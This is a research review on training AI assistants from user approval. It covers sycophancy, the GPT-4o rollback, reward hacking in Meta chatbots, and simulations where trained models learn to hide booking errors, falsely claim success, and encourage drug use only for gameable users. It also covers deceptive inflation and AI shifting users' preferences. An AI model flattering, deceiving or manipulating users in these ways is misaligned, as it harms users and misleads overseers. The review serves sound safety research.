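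Reversing both signs, so that β = −1 and the flattering answer has a value of −1.10, leaves the product βU at 1.10 and the prediction at 75%. But under this second explanation, the user prefers the candid answer and tends to choose what they like less. An assistant would flatter the user if it accepted the first explanation and be candid if it accepted the second. Each click is equally probable under both, so a developer who starts out thinking the first is 99 times as likely as the second will still think so after a million clicks.

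*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour of any kind, on its own, does not determine what a person wants. The paper describes a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, so the person's behaviour is p(R). Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite. Then −p acting on −R also produces p(R), so the same behaviour fits both a person who wants R and a person who wants the opposite. More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

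Adding two minus signs makes an explanation hardly any more complicated, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the reversed one. An even simpler explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves in a certain way. This fits every possible record of clicks, so behaviour alone can't show that someone has preferences. It also can't show that they have none, since for any reward, some planner would lead to the same behaviour.

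Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions a machine needs about people's wants and errors "normative assumptions." People rely on such assumptions all the time when they judge one another irrational, and they often agree about when someone is. Hardly anyone would believe that a user systematically picks what they dislike, so a developer can reasonably rule that out.

Choosing between explanations that are all believable is harder. The same 75% also fits β = 0.1 and a value of 11, which would mean the user cares ten times as much but chooses much less reliably. Under both explanations the user prefers the flattering answer, but the amount at stake differs, which matters if the assistant has to decide whether to interrupt the user with a question. The clicks fit equally well with a third possibility, that the user slightly prefers candour but has a consistent weakness for praise.

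Asking the user helps, but an answer such as "I'd rather hear the truth" is also behaviour, and it is evidence of a preference only if people usually mean what they say and know what they want. Developers can test part of this assumption by checking whether what people say predicts what they later reward. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. How participants rated general qualities such as creativity relative to one another in a survey didn't predict this. A plain request about something the user can see may therefore be better evidence than an abstract priority.

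### Where feedback is more reliable

Ghafouri and colleagues think people plausibly have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They don't measure this directly, but other results fit it. The kidney choices were steadiest when nearly all the facts favoured one patient. In PluriHarms, two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs received the same average rating, and 89% of annotators scored them within 15 points of each other. In the two more technical pairs, one about the reactor and one about finding weaknesses in software, only about 60% did.

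A clear difference helps only if the annotator is paying attention. One PRISM participant gave a score of 91 on one occasion and 50 on another to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. A sensible score was surely near zero both times.

Close calls need more caution because mistakes there can do more damage. Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing the 30% of labels where the preferred answer had the largest lead changed how one model ranked 23% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the smallest lead changed 40%, almost as many as reversing half of all the labels at random. Real annotators wouldn't get every close call backwards, so the experiment overstates the likely harm, but it suggests that an average error rate can hide a serious problem if the errors fall mostly on close calls.

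Developers can find out where their own data are unreliable at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their first answer. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. If annotators keep changing their minds about which answer to the would-be freelancer is better, the developer can ask separately about accuracy and tone, or let annotators say they can't decide.

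## Whether people approve of what they would later reject

Repeating questions helps a developer find annotators who waver, but not people who consistently approve of something they would later regret. The user who gave a thumbs-up to the flattering answer about going freelance might do so every time, and still wish a year later that the assistant had pressed the question about savings.

To observe such a reversal directly, a study would have to follow someone who approves of an answer and see whether they change their mind after learning more about it or living with the result. Researchers rarely have such evidence. More often they have a rating from one moment and a separate reason to think the answer was bad for the person, such as a false claim in it or other people's judgment of the advice. They then have to assume that the person would reject the answer.

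### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT that it later withdrew for flattering users. OpenAI found that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. On 28 April, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

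Users had seemed to like the update in A/B tests, in which OpenAI usually tries a new model on a small number of users. The update also did well on OpenAI's own test questions, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said this one felt slightly off. Nobody flagged sycophancy by name, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

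In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, it said the update had combined several changes, including the reward based on thumbs data, better use of the assistant's memory of past chats, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs reward probably amplified the shift.

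Changes that look harmless one at a time can easily do this together. Suppose the candid answer about going freelance leads the flattering one by 1.0 in the combined reward, and each of three changes adds 0.4 to the flattering answer. A team that tests each change separately would find nothing wrong, because the candid answer would still lead by 0.6. It would still lead by 0.2 after any two changes, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and training starts to favour it.

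OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs reward from the effects of the other changes. Simulations in which researchers train a model on user feedback alone can better isolate that effect. The episode is stronger evidence about the limits of A/B testing, because users' approval in the tests didn't reveal a fault that OpenAI recognised after two days of wider use.

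OpenAI's rejection of the update is weaker evidence that users changed their minds. The company relied on early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but didn't report whether the people who liked the model in the tests later turned against it. Some may have continued to like it. OpenAI rejected the update because the behaviour didn't meet its own expectations, and its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. It judged the behaviour by the standard of a good assistant and presumed that users would share that judgment.

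### What a thumbs-up responds to

Nie and colleagues cite the ChatGPT episode in explaining why they didn't train Meta's social chatbots directly on predicted thumbs ratings. Besides the biases towards final answers, friendly endings and particular activities, they found that their predictors relied too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the chat. A user who has just thanked the chatbot for a good answer is more likely to give a thumbs-up, whatever the next reply contains.

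These biases don't show that anyone approved of something they would later reject. A user who leaves a clarifying question unrated, then gives a thumbs-up to the answer it made possible, would probably stand by that rating. The error arises when the developer credits only the last reply, which can train a bad habit into the model even if no user would take back their rating.

The predictors had looked promising as a measure of quality. When Nie and colleagues compared versions of the chatbot in a small study, the predictors gave results similar to those of the reward model based on annotators' choices. But a score that tracks quality across ordinary replies can stop doing so once a model is heavily trained to raise that score.

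The team had seen this happen with its main reward models in the twelfth version of the chatbot. On conversations with the public, the reward model rated the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations the figure was only 43.7%. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, after rising 18.2% with the previous version. The team has since tried to keep these win rates below 65%, and treats anything higher as a warning.

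Measuring live engagement exposed the problem in this case, but engagement has a similar weakness as a goal. Nie and colleagues judged each version by how regularly people used the chatbots over seven days and how much they used them. Someone who chats until two every morning and wishes they didn't would count as a success. The tests didn't include a question about whether users were glad of the time they had spent.

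Chatbots can also pick up unwanted habits from sources other than ratings. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so they could no longer earn a reward. The chatbot still went from using an average of 0.2 emojis per reply to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of the earlier conversation. Flattery might spread in the same way if a user's past chats are full of it. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

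### Conversations that may leave users worse off

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of conversations that could disempower the user. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the features of a conversation that could lead to one of these results. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that colleagues are spying on them, call a user's partner toxic, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

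The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In a check against human labels, over 95% of its ratings were within one step on a four-step severity scale. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

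Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential were rated thumbs-up more often than average.

The mix of subjects probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers found consistent patterns across all the subjects they checked. It could still account for part of it, since users often give a thumbs-down when something fails, such as code that doesn't run, and conversations about relationships offer fewer chances for an obvious failure. The researchers couldn't rule out other explanations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

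The results were different in conversations where the harm seemed to have already happened. Some users had sent messages Claude wrote, for example to a partner or relative, and came back upset. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of this regret had a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Other users had come to believe something false, such as an elaborate conspiracy, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. Their conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and most of these users still believed it.

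In these studies, the users who regretted their messages come closest to approving of something and later rejecting it. They accepted a draft, acted on it, and then disowned it in their own words. But their thumbs ratings were also unfavourable, which fits OpenAI's experience that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The users who had adopted false beliefs gave favourable ratings, but they mostly showed no later rejection to measure. Sharma and colleagues presume that these users would object if they knew the truth. That is reasonable for someone who cuts off a sister over an imaginary plot, since hardly anyone wants to do that.

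After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with the messages, because people tend to find out soon enough when a message has gone badly. It would help less with users who hold mistaken beliefs, because they may remain satisfied for as long as they hold them.

The ratings also leave out people who regret something and never return to say so. Suppose 1,000 users send a message that the assistant wrote, and 100 of them regret it. Thirty satisfied users click thumbs-up, and five of those with regrets come back to click thumbs-down. The approval rate is 30 out of 35, or 86%. If 300 had regretted it and still only five had come back, the rate would be the same. This is why Sharma and colleagues regard their counts of actual harm as minimums. In the week they studied, they found signs that users had acted against their values in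 0.018% of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%.

### Whether a reward model passes the problem on

A reward model trained on more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might not score these conversations as highly as users seem to. Sharma and colleagues tested one with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The larger N is, the more the result depends on the reward model's scores, so the method shows what training on those scores would encourage.

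Suppose 40% of a model's answers to some prompt are disempowering, and N is 4. A reward model whose scores are unrelated to disempowerment will pick a disempowering answer 40% of the time. One that always scores disempowering answers lower will pick one only when all four are disempowering, which happens with probability 0.4⁴, or about 3%. One that always scores them higher will pick one whenever at least one of the four is disempowering, which happens with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

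The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among them. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of chosen answers that were disempowering. So this reward model didn't favour disempowering answers as strongly as users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably guard against them either. The average can also hide opposite results on different prompts, and on some prompts the reward model did favour the disempowering answer.

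The prompts were artificial, and the researchers had selected them from 3,600 candidates because they tended to produce bad answers. The model that judged the answers was also inconsistent, sometimes classifying two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A reward model may have had little basis for distinguishing between such answers.

Another possible explanation for the thumbs-up ratings, according to Sharma and colleagues, is that people have a robust desire to defer. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes hand over decisions willingly and with good reason. Someone exhausted by a dispute with a landlord may want the assistant to write every email and may still be glad of it years later. The same transcript could come from someone who is slowly losing confidence in their own judgment. The researchers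 suggest interviewing users, which would help to distinguish the two cases, because a classifier can only infer what a person values from the transcript. If most of these users would endorse handing the decision over, their thumbs-up was accurate and the label "disempowering" was wrong.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran experiments on how flattering advice affects people. They first measured how common such advice is across 11 models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3 family. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but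 the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested, so current rates may differ.

The experiments on people depend less on which model is current. In two of them, 1,605 participants each imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. The AI took the participant's side in roughly half of these chats. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

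In the live chats, people who received approval rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who received disapproval, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger for people who imagined a conflict, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for repair. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

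People nonetheless gave the approving AI better ratings. They scored its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many called it objective or fair. A developer who trained on these ratings would make the assistant more likely to take the user's side.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the advice in one experiment, making half of the replies warm and informal and half neutral. Tone made no significant difference to how people judged themselves, which supports the distinction in OpenAI's guidance between adapting an assistant's style to users and changing its assessment to suit them. In another experiment, participants who believed that a person had written the advice trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but the approving replies swayed both groups about equally. Telling users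 that they are talking to an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them.

None of this measures whether people later rejected the advice. Participants answered immediately after receiving it, and the researchers didn't ask them again once they had made up with the other person or failed to. Each participant also used only one kind of AI, so the claim that people prefer the approving one is based on comparing two groups' ratings. That comparison doesn't show which reply a person would pick after reading both.

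Some evidence supports the presumption that participants would object. In an exploratory analysis, the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Most people would accept that the other side of a quarrel is relevant to whether they should apologise, so the disapproving replies may have helped participants make a more informed judgment. If so, the difference between the groups roughly estimates how much more information would have changed the flattered participants' views.

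The experiment can't confirm that estimate because it compared approval only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving AI persuading people to apologise too readily. Other readers had agreed that the participant's side was in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged who was at fault in the live chats. Some of the people who left those chats convinced that they were right presumably were. Researchers could test the presumption directly by showing participants the other person's account afterwards and asking them to rate the same advice again.

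### When asking people works better than watching them

The evidence so far suggests that people rate some bad answers highly. But in a comparison from social media, people's ratings were better than engagement, a form of revealed preference. Feeds mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and time spent looking.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of the platform, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like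 each one.

The platform's ranking selected angrier tweets than the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Its political tweets also made readers feel worse about people on the other side of politics. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking. Yet participants said they liked its tweets only slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. So users were spending time on political material they said they didn't want.

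Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they rated highest. It contained less anger, sadness and partisanship than the platform's selection, and readers felt happier. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, the feed greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more from their own side. This tie-breaking rule is a small example of adding a norm to stated preferences.

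This feed was exploratory and drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them selected by the platform's engagement ranking. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues did not follow anyone over time, but they did measure a conflict within the same person, between the preferences implied by the ranking and those the person stated when asked. They presumed that the survey answers were more reflective, though someone working through 20 tweets for a survey may not reflect for long.

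A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feed with broader statements of what people care about. In autumn 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users of X about a standard set of 19 values, including tradition and caring. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in those posts, so they were following accounts that broadly suited them. Their values correlated at −0.15 with the values that the platform's ranking promoted. This second correlation was more negative for Democrats, and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

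People tended to like and repost posts that fit their stated values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the average correlation was close to zero among Republicans and slightly negative among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the ranking algorithm learns from these arguments and then shows people more posts to argue with. They haven't tested this causally, and the usable engagement records came from only 149 people.

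Users click thumbs-up on purpose to show approval of an assistant's response, so the rating is closer to a "like" on a feed than to an angry reply. It should therefore be a better guide to a person's values than the time they spend chatting. The feed studies give developers a reason to prefer ratings to engagement, though one might conclude the opposite from the GPT-4o episode alone.

The two sets of results are compatible because people can report only the problems they notice. A reader can tell that a tweet has made them angry and say they would rather not see more like it. The user who regretted sending a message also noticed a problem, and the ratings reflected it. But when an assistant tells a user that their colleagues are plotting against them, or that they owe nobody an apology, the user usually has no sign that anything is wrong. Asking for ratings more often, or wording the request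 better, would produce the same thumbs-up unless somebody also told the user what the assistant had left out.

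## How training on approval can change or mislead the people who give it

If developers only read users' ratings, a slight bias towards flattery would make them overestimate some answers but do little other harm. When they train on the ratings, the assistant gives more of whatever earned approval, so training can enlarge a small bias even if nobody's preferences change. Training can also favour answers that affect the rater, by hiding a failure from them or changing what they want.

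### How a small bias grows

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. When 100 judges compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, 55 pick the agreeing one. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that split into a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If every agreeing answer has this advantage, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20/β), where β is again the strength of the drift penalty. The share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 23% at β = 1, to 65% at β = 0.1, and to 93% at β = 0.05, even though the judges were almost evenly split.

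Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, training changes it by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here r is an answer's reward, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over the other answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

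The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, so a few unusual answers can decide the outcome. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and the other half correct the user, and every correction scores 1. Among the agreeing answers, 95% score 0, but 5% are charming and score 3. The average score for agreement is only 0.15, and training at β = 1 cuts the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 42%. Stronger training, at β = 0.5, raises the share to 74%, with nearly all of those answers being charming ones. A developer who had tried only the lighter training would have concluded that the reward discouraged flattery.

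The factor p(1 − p) limits the change in a model that almost never agrees with a false belief. If the model agrees in 0.1% of answers before training, the 55-to-45 split at β = 0.1 raises that share to only 0.7%. But developers often train in rounds. If each round starts from the previous round's model, the share reaches about 5% after two rounds, 29% after three and 75% after four.

Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose penalising agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Someone would still have to identify which of a user's beliefs are false, which is feasible in arithmetic but much harder when the user describes a quarrel.

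Real users' feedback had a similar effect when Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant on predicted heart reactions. In their data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The share of the assistant's messages containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the version trained with a lower weight on hearts, and to 2.8% in the version with a higher weight. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight said goodbye repeatedly.

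Some ways of earning approval impair the user's judgment, unlike a needless goodbye, which is only annoying. A thumbs-up adds the same amount to the reward whether the assistant solved the user's problem, concealed it, or persuaded the user to stop caring about it.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn such methods through training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety. In each round, the model held new conversations, and another language model simulated the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers then used a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

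The study used four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use, and wanted encouragement to give in. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and had a good experience if they did. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

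The starting model behaved well almost everywhere, though it gave some bad advice in the third setting. Within a few rounds of training, harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence, and the political assistant agreed with extreme views. In the third setting, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the harmful step much more often.

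The booking assistant stopped mentioning errors, since users tended to rate it lower when it did. Instead, it sometimes told them that the booking had succeeded, and at other times tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour increase in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

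Users of a therapy chatbot are unlikely to all reward bad advice, so the researchers divided them into a "gameable" group, who could be led to approve of harmful replies, and a larger group who couldn't. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background information described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers left that description out.

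So small a group is enough because targeting gameable users yields the highest total rating, however few they are. Suppose 98 of 100 users give +1 for candid advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other two do the reverse. A model that is candid with everyone scores 98 − 2 = 96, and one that encourages everyone scores −96. A model that can tell the groups apart scores 100 by encouraging only the two and being candid with the rest. A developer watching the average rating would see a slight improvement, from 0.96 to 1.

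### Safeguards that partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed. Han and colleagues had a related problem with real data. Their predictor of hearts sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals,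 which users seldom reward, and filtering the data with a safety classifier barely helped.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the damage. The trained models often scored no worse than the original, and any difference in scores disappeared when only 2% of users were gameable. Adding safety data improved the therapy chatbot's scores without making it much safer. A general benchmark is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful replies, so developers also need to read conversations like those used in training.

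The researchers also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied, and in that reasoning it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer, so this doesn't prove an intention to manipulate. But a monitor reading the reasoning could find a plausible concern for the user's welfare alongside advice to take drugs.

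### What simulated users can show

The simulated users followed the researchers' prompts when giving ratings, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, and they call the third setting unrealistic. But they argue that the result for the 2% requires only a small minority of gameable users. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

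The studies by Sharma, Cheng and their colleagues make the premise more plausible because real people gave high ratings to advice that could mislead them. Neither study trained a model on those ratings. Han and colleagues did train a model on real feedback, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, but they didn't measure whether the assistant had begun to treat vulnerable users differently.

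A later study suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the model and the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of the therapy, first-time advice and political settings. Half of the simulated users were gameable. They measured how much more harmful or flattering the models' replies became to these users than to the others.

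In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the other two settings they exploited these users more, with correlations of 0.81 for first-time advice and 0.72 for politics. Describing the advice chatbot as a therapist alone removed the link between size and exploitation. When the researchers also stated explicitly which users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style, the pattern came close to the one in the therapy setting. Larger models seem better both at following explicit cues that call for caution and at noticing from someone's tone that they want approval.

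Safety training helped in the therapy setting. Two models of about 7 billion parameters that lacked it became as exploitative as the smallest chat models. But the models' first replies didn't predict which ones would become exploitative. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no exploitation for the first half of training, then became more exploitative than the smaller models.

The training method may also matter. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the 2024 experiments used the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated of 160 conversations in each round, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if a user liked it. Their own method compared five replies to the same prompt, and could reinforce only replies the model already gave fairly often. The models could also raise their simulated ratings without doing harm. In the two advice settings, for example, asking the user a question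 raised the reward too.

The simulations indicate that training on approval can produce a model that targets users who reward harmful replies, if their messages reveal that they do. How often this happens in a real product is still unknown, as Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulated ratings also agreed poorly with a second language model's ratings.

### Judges who can't see everything

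The booking assistant could mislead any user, gullible or not, because none could see the error. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that people see only part of what happened, but judge sensibly based on what they believe happened. Training then favours whatever looks best to the people judging.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the judge reads a log. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user discovers it later. On average, reporting errors is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and hiding them 3 − 2 = 1.

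If the log is silent, the judge can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried, and not trying is worth 0. A judge who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values a silent log at −0.4. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, more than the 2.5 for reporting them, so training favours hiding them. Honest reporting would look better only if the judge put the chance of a hidden failure above 25%.

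But suspicion also has a drawback. Suppose a different program shows no message when it installs correctly, unless the agent turns on a long log that the user dislikes. A success without the log is worth 5, a success with it 4, a visible failure −1 and not trying 0. If success and failure are equally likely, the best choice is to install without the log, which is worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for installing with it.

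Let t be the judge's confidence that silence means success. A silent log looks worth 5t to the judge. Not trying always produces a silent log, so it also looks worth 5t. Installing quietly looks worth only 2.5t − 0.5, because half the attempts end in a visible error. Training therefore favours the long log if t is below 0.3 and not trying if t is above 0.3. It never favours installing quietly, which is the best choice, however much or little the judge trusts the agent.

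Lang and colleagues call the two faults deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, an agent improves how it appears by making the judge overestimate it more. In overjustification, it gives up some real value so that the judge underestimates it less, like a student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked. When the same events always produce the same log, and training settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, the agent must show at least one of these faults compared with the truly best behaviour. The reason is that

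apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

If the chosen behaviour looks better but is worse, either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. This does not require an intention to deceive. The proof also covers direct preference optimisation.

Developers could correct for the information a judge is missing if they knew what the judge believed. This correction led to the best behaviour in three of four small tests with a simulated judge whose beliefs were known exactly, though in one of the three it did so by luck. In the fourth test, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had been set to hide errors, so the judge's comparisons couldn't reveal how much the judge would mind the hiding. Real judges' beliefs differ and are hard to measure, which is one reason to let people see what happened before they rate an answer.

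### When the person's preferences change

Showing people everything wouldn't be enough if the assistant had already changed what they wanted. Economists and AI researchers usually describe a person with one fixed reward function. In the dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change θ along with the rest of the world. An action can therefore be good by the person's standards before the change and bad by their standards afterwards.

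In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone counts as zero, the total over n steps is

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

After two steps the total is zero, after three it is 100, and after ten it is 800. A system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

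This total uses real-time preferences, since Bob judges each step by what he wants at that step. Every step scores −100 by his initial preferences, so the system should leave him alone. Even the first step scores +100 by his final preferences, because he is already a conspiracy theorist when he looks back. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems trained on engagement to scoring by real-time preferences. They liken standard RLHF to scoring by final preferences, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

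The initial version looks safest here only because Bob starts out with sensible preferences. If he already believed conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them to him and pull him back if he began to lose interest. Asking him again every month wouldn't help, because he would repeat the preference that the system had preserved.

Planning less far ahead is not a general solution either. It would protect Bob, but it would encourage clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. A system that plans further ahead takes that lost trust into account, but it can also gain from slower kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which one action changes the person permanently. If average approval is even slightly higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change, however much approval it loses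 at first.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system that can influence the person it serves.

| Objective | Preferences that judge the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
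| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each step without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still encourage bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, with no influence on them allowed | Often leaves the system little to do |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
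| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that each of the eight either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The privileged objective, which would include Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, is only as good as the choice of preferences behind it.

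Under the last objective, a policy is acceptable only if every reachable version of the person would find it at least as good as having no AI system. This protects Bob from being turned into a conspiracy theorist, but it also gives that possible Bob a veto, even if he never comes to exist. If he would hate a course on weighing evidence, the system couldn't offer it to the Bob who asked for it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective may be too restrictive but remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

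### Choosing for a changed self

Philosophers have studied the same problem in decisions people make for themselves. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that aren't. Someone who wants to swim tonight usually wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. A young person who longs to be a poet may want to become one even if the longing fades.

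Carroll and colleagues adapt the poet case to show that serving initial preferences can also change people in ways they dislike. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, though he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would push him into the life of a poet and keep him there, even though he would then hate it.

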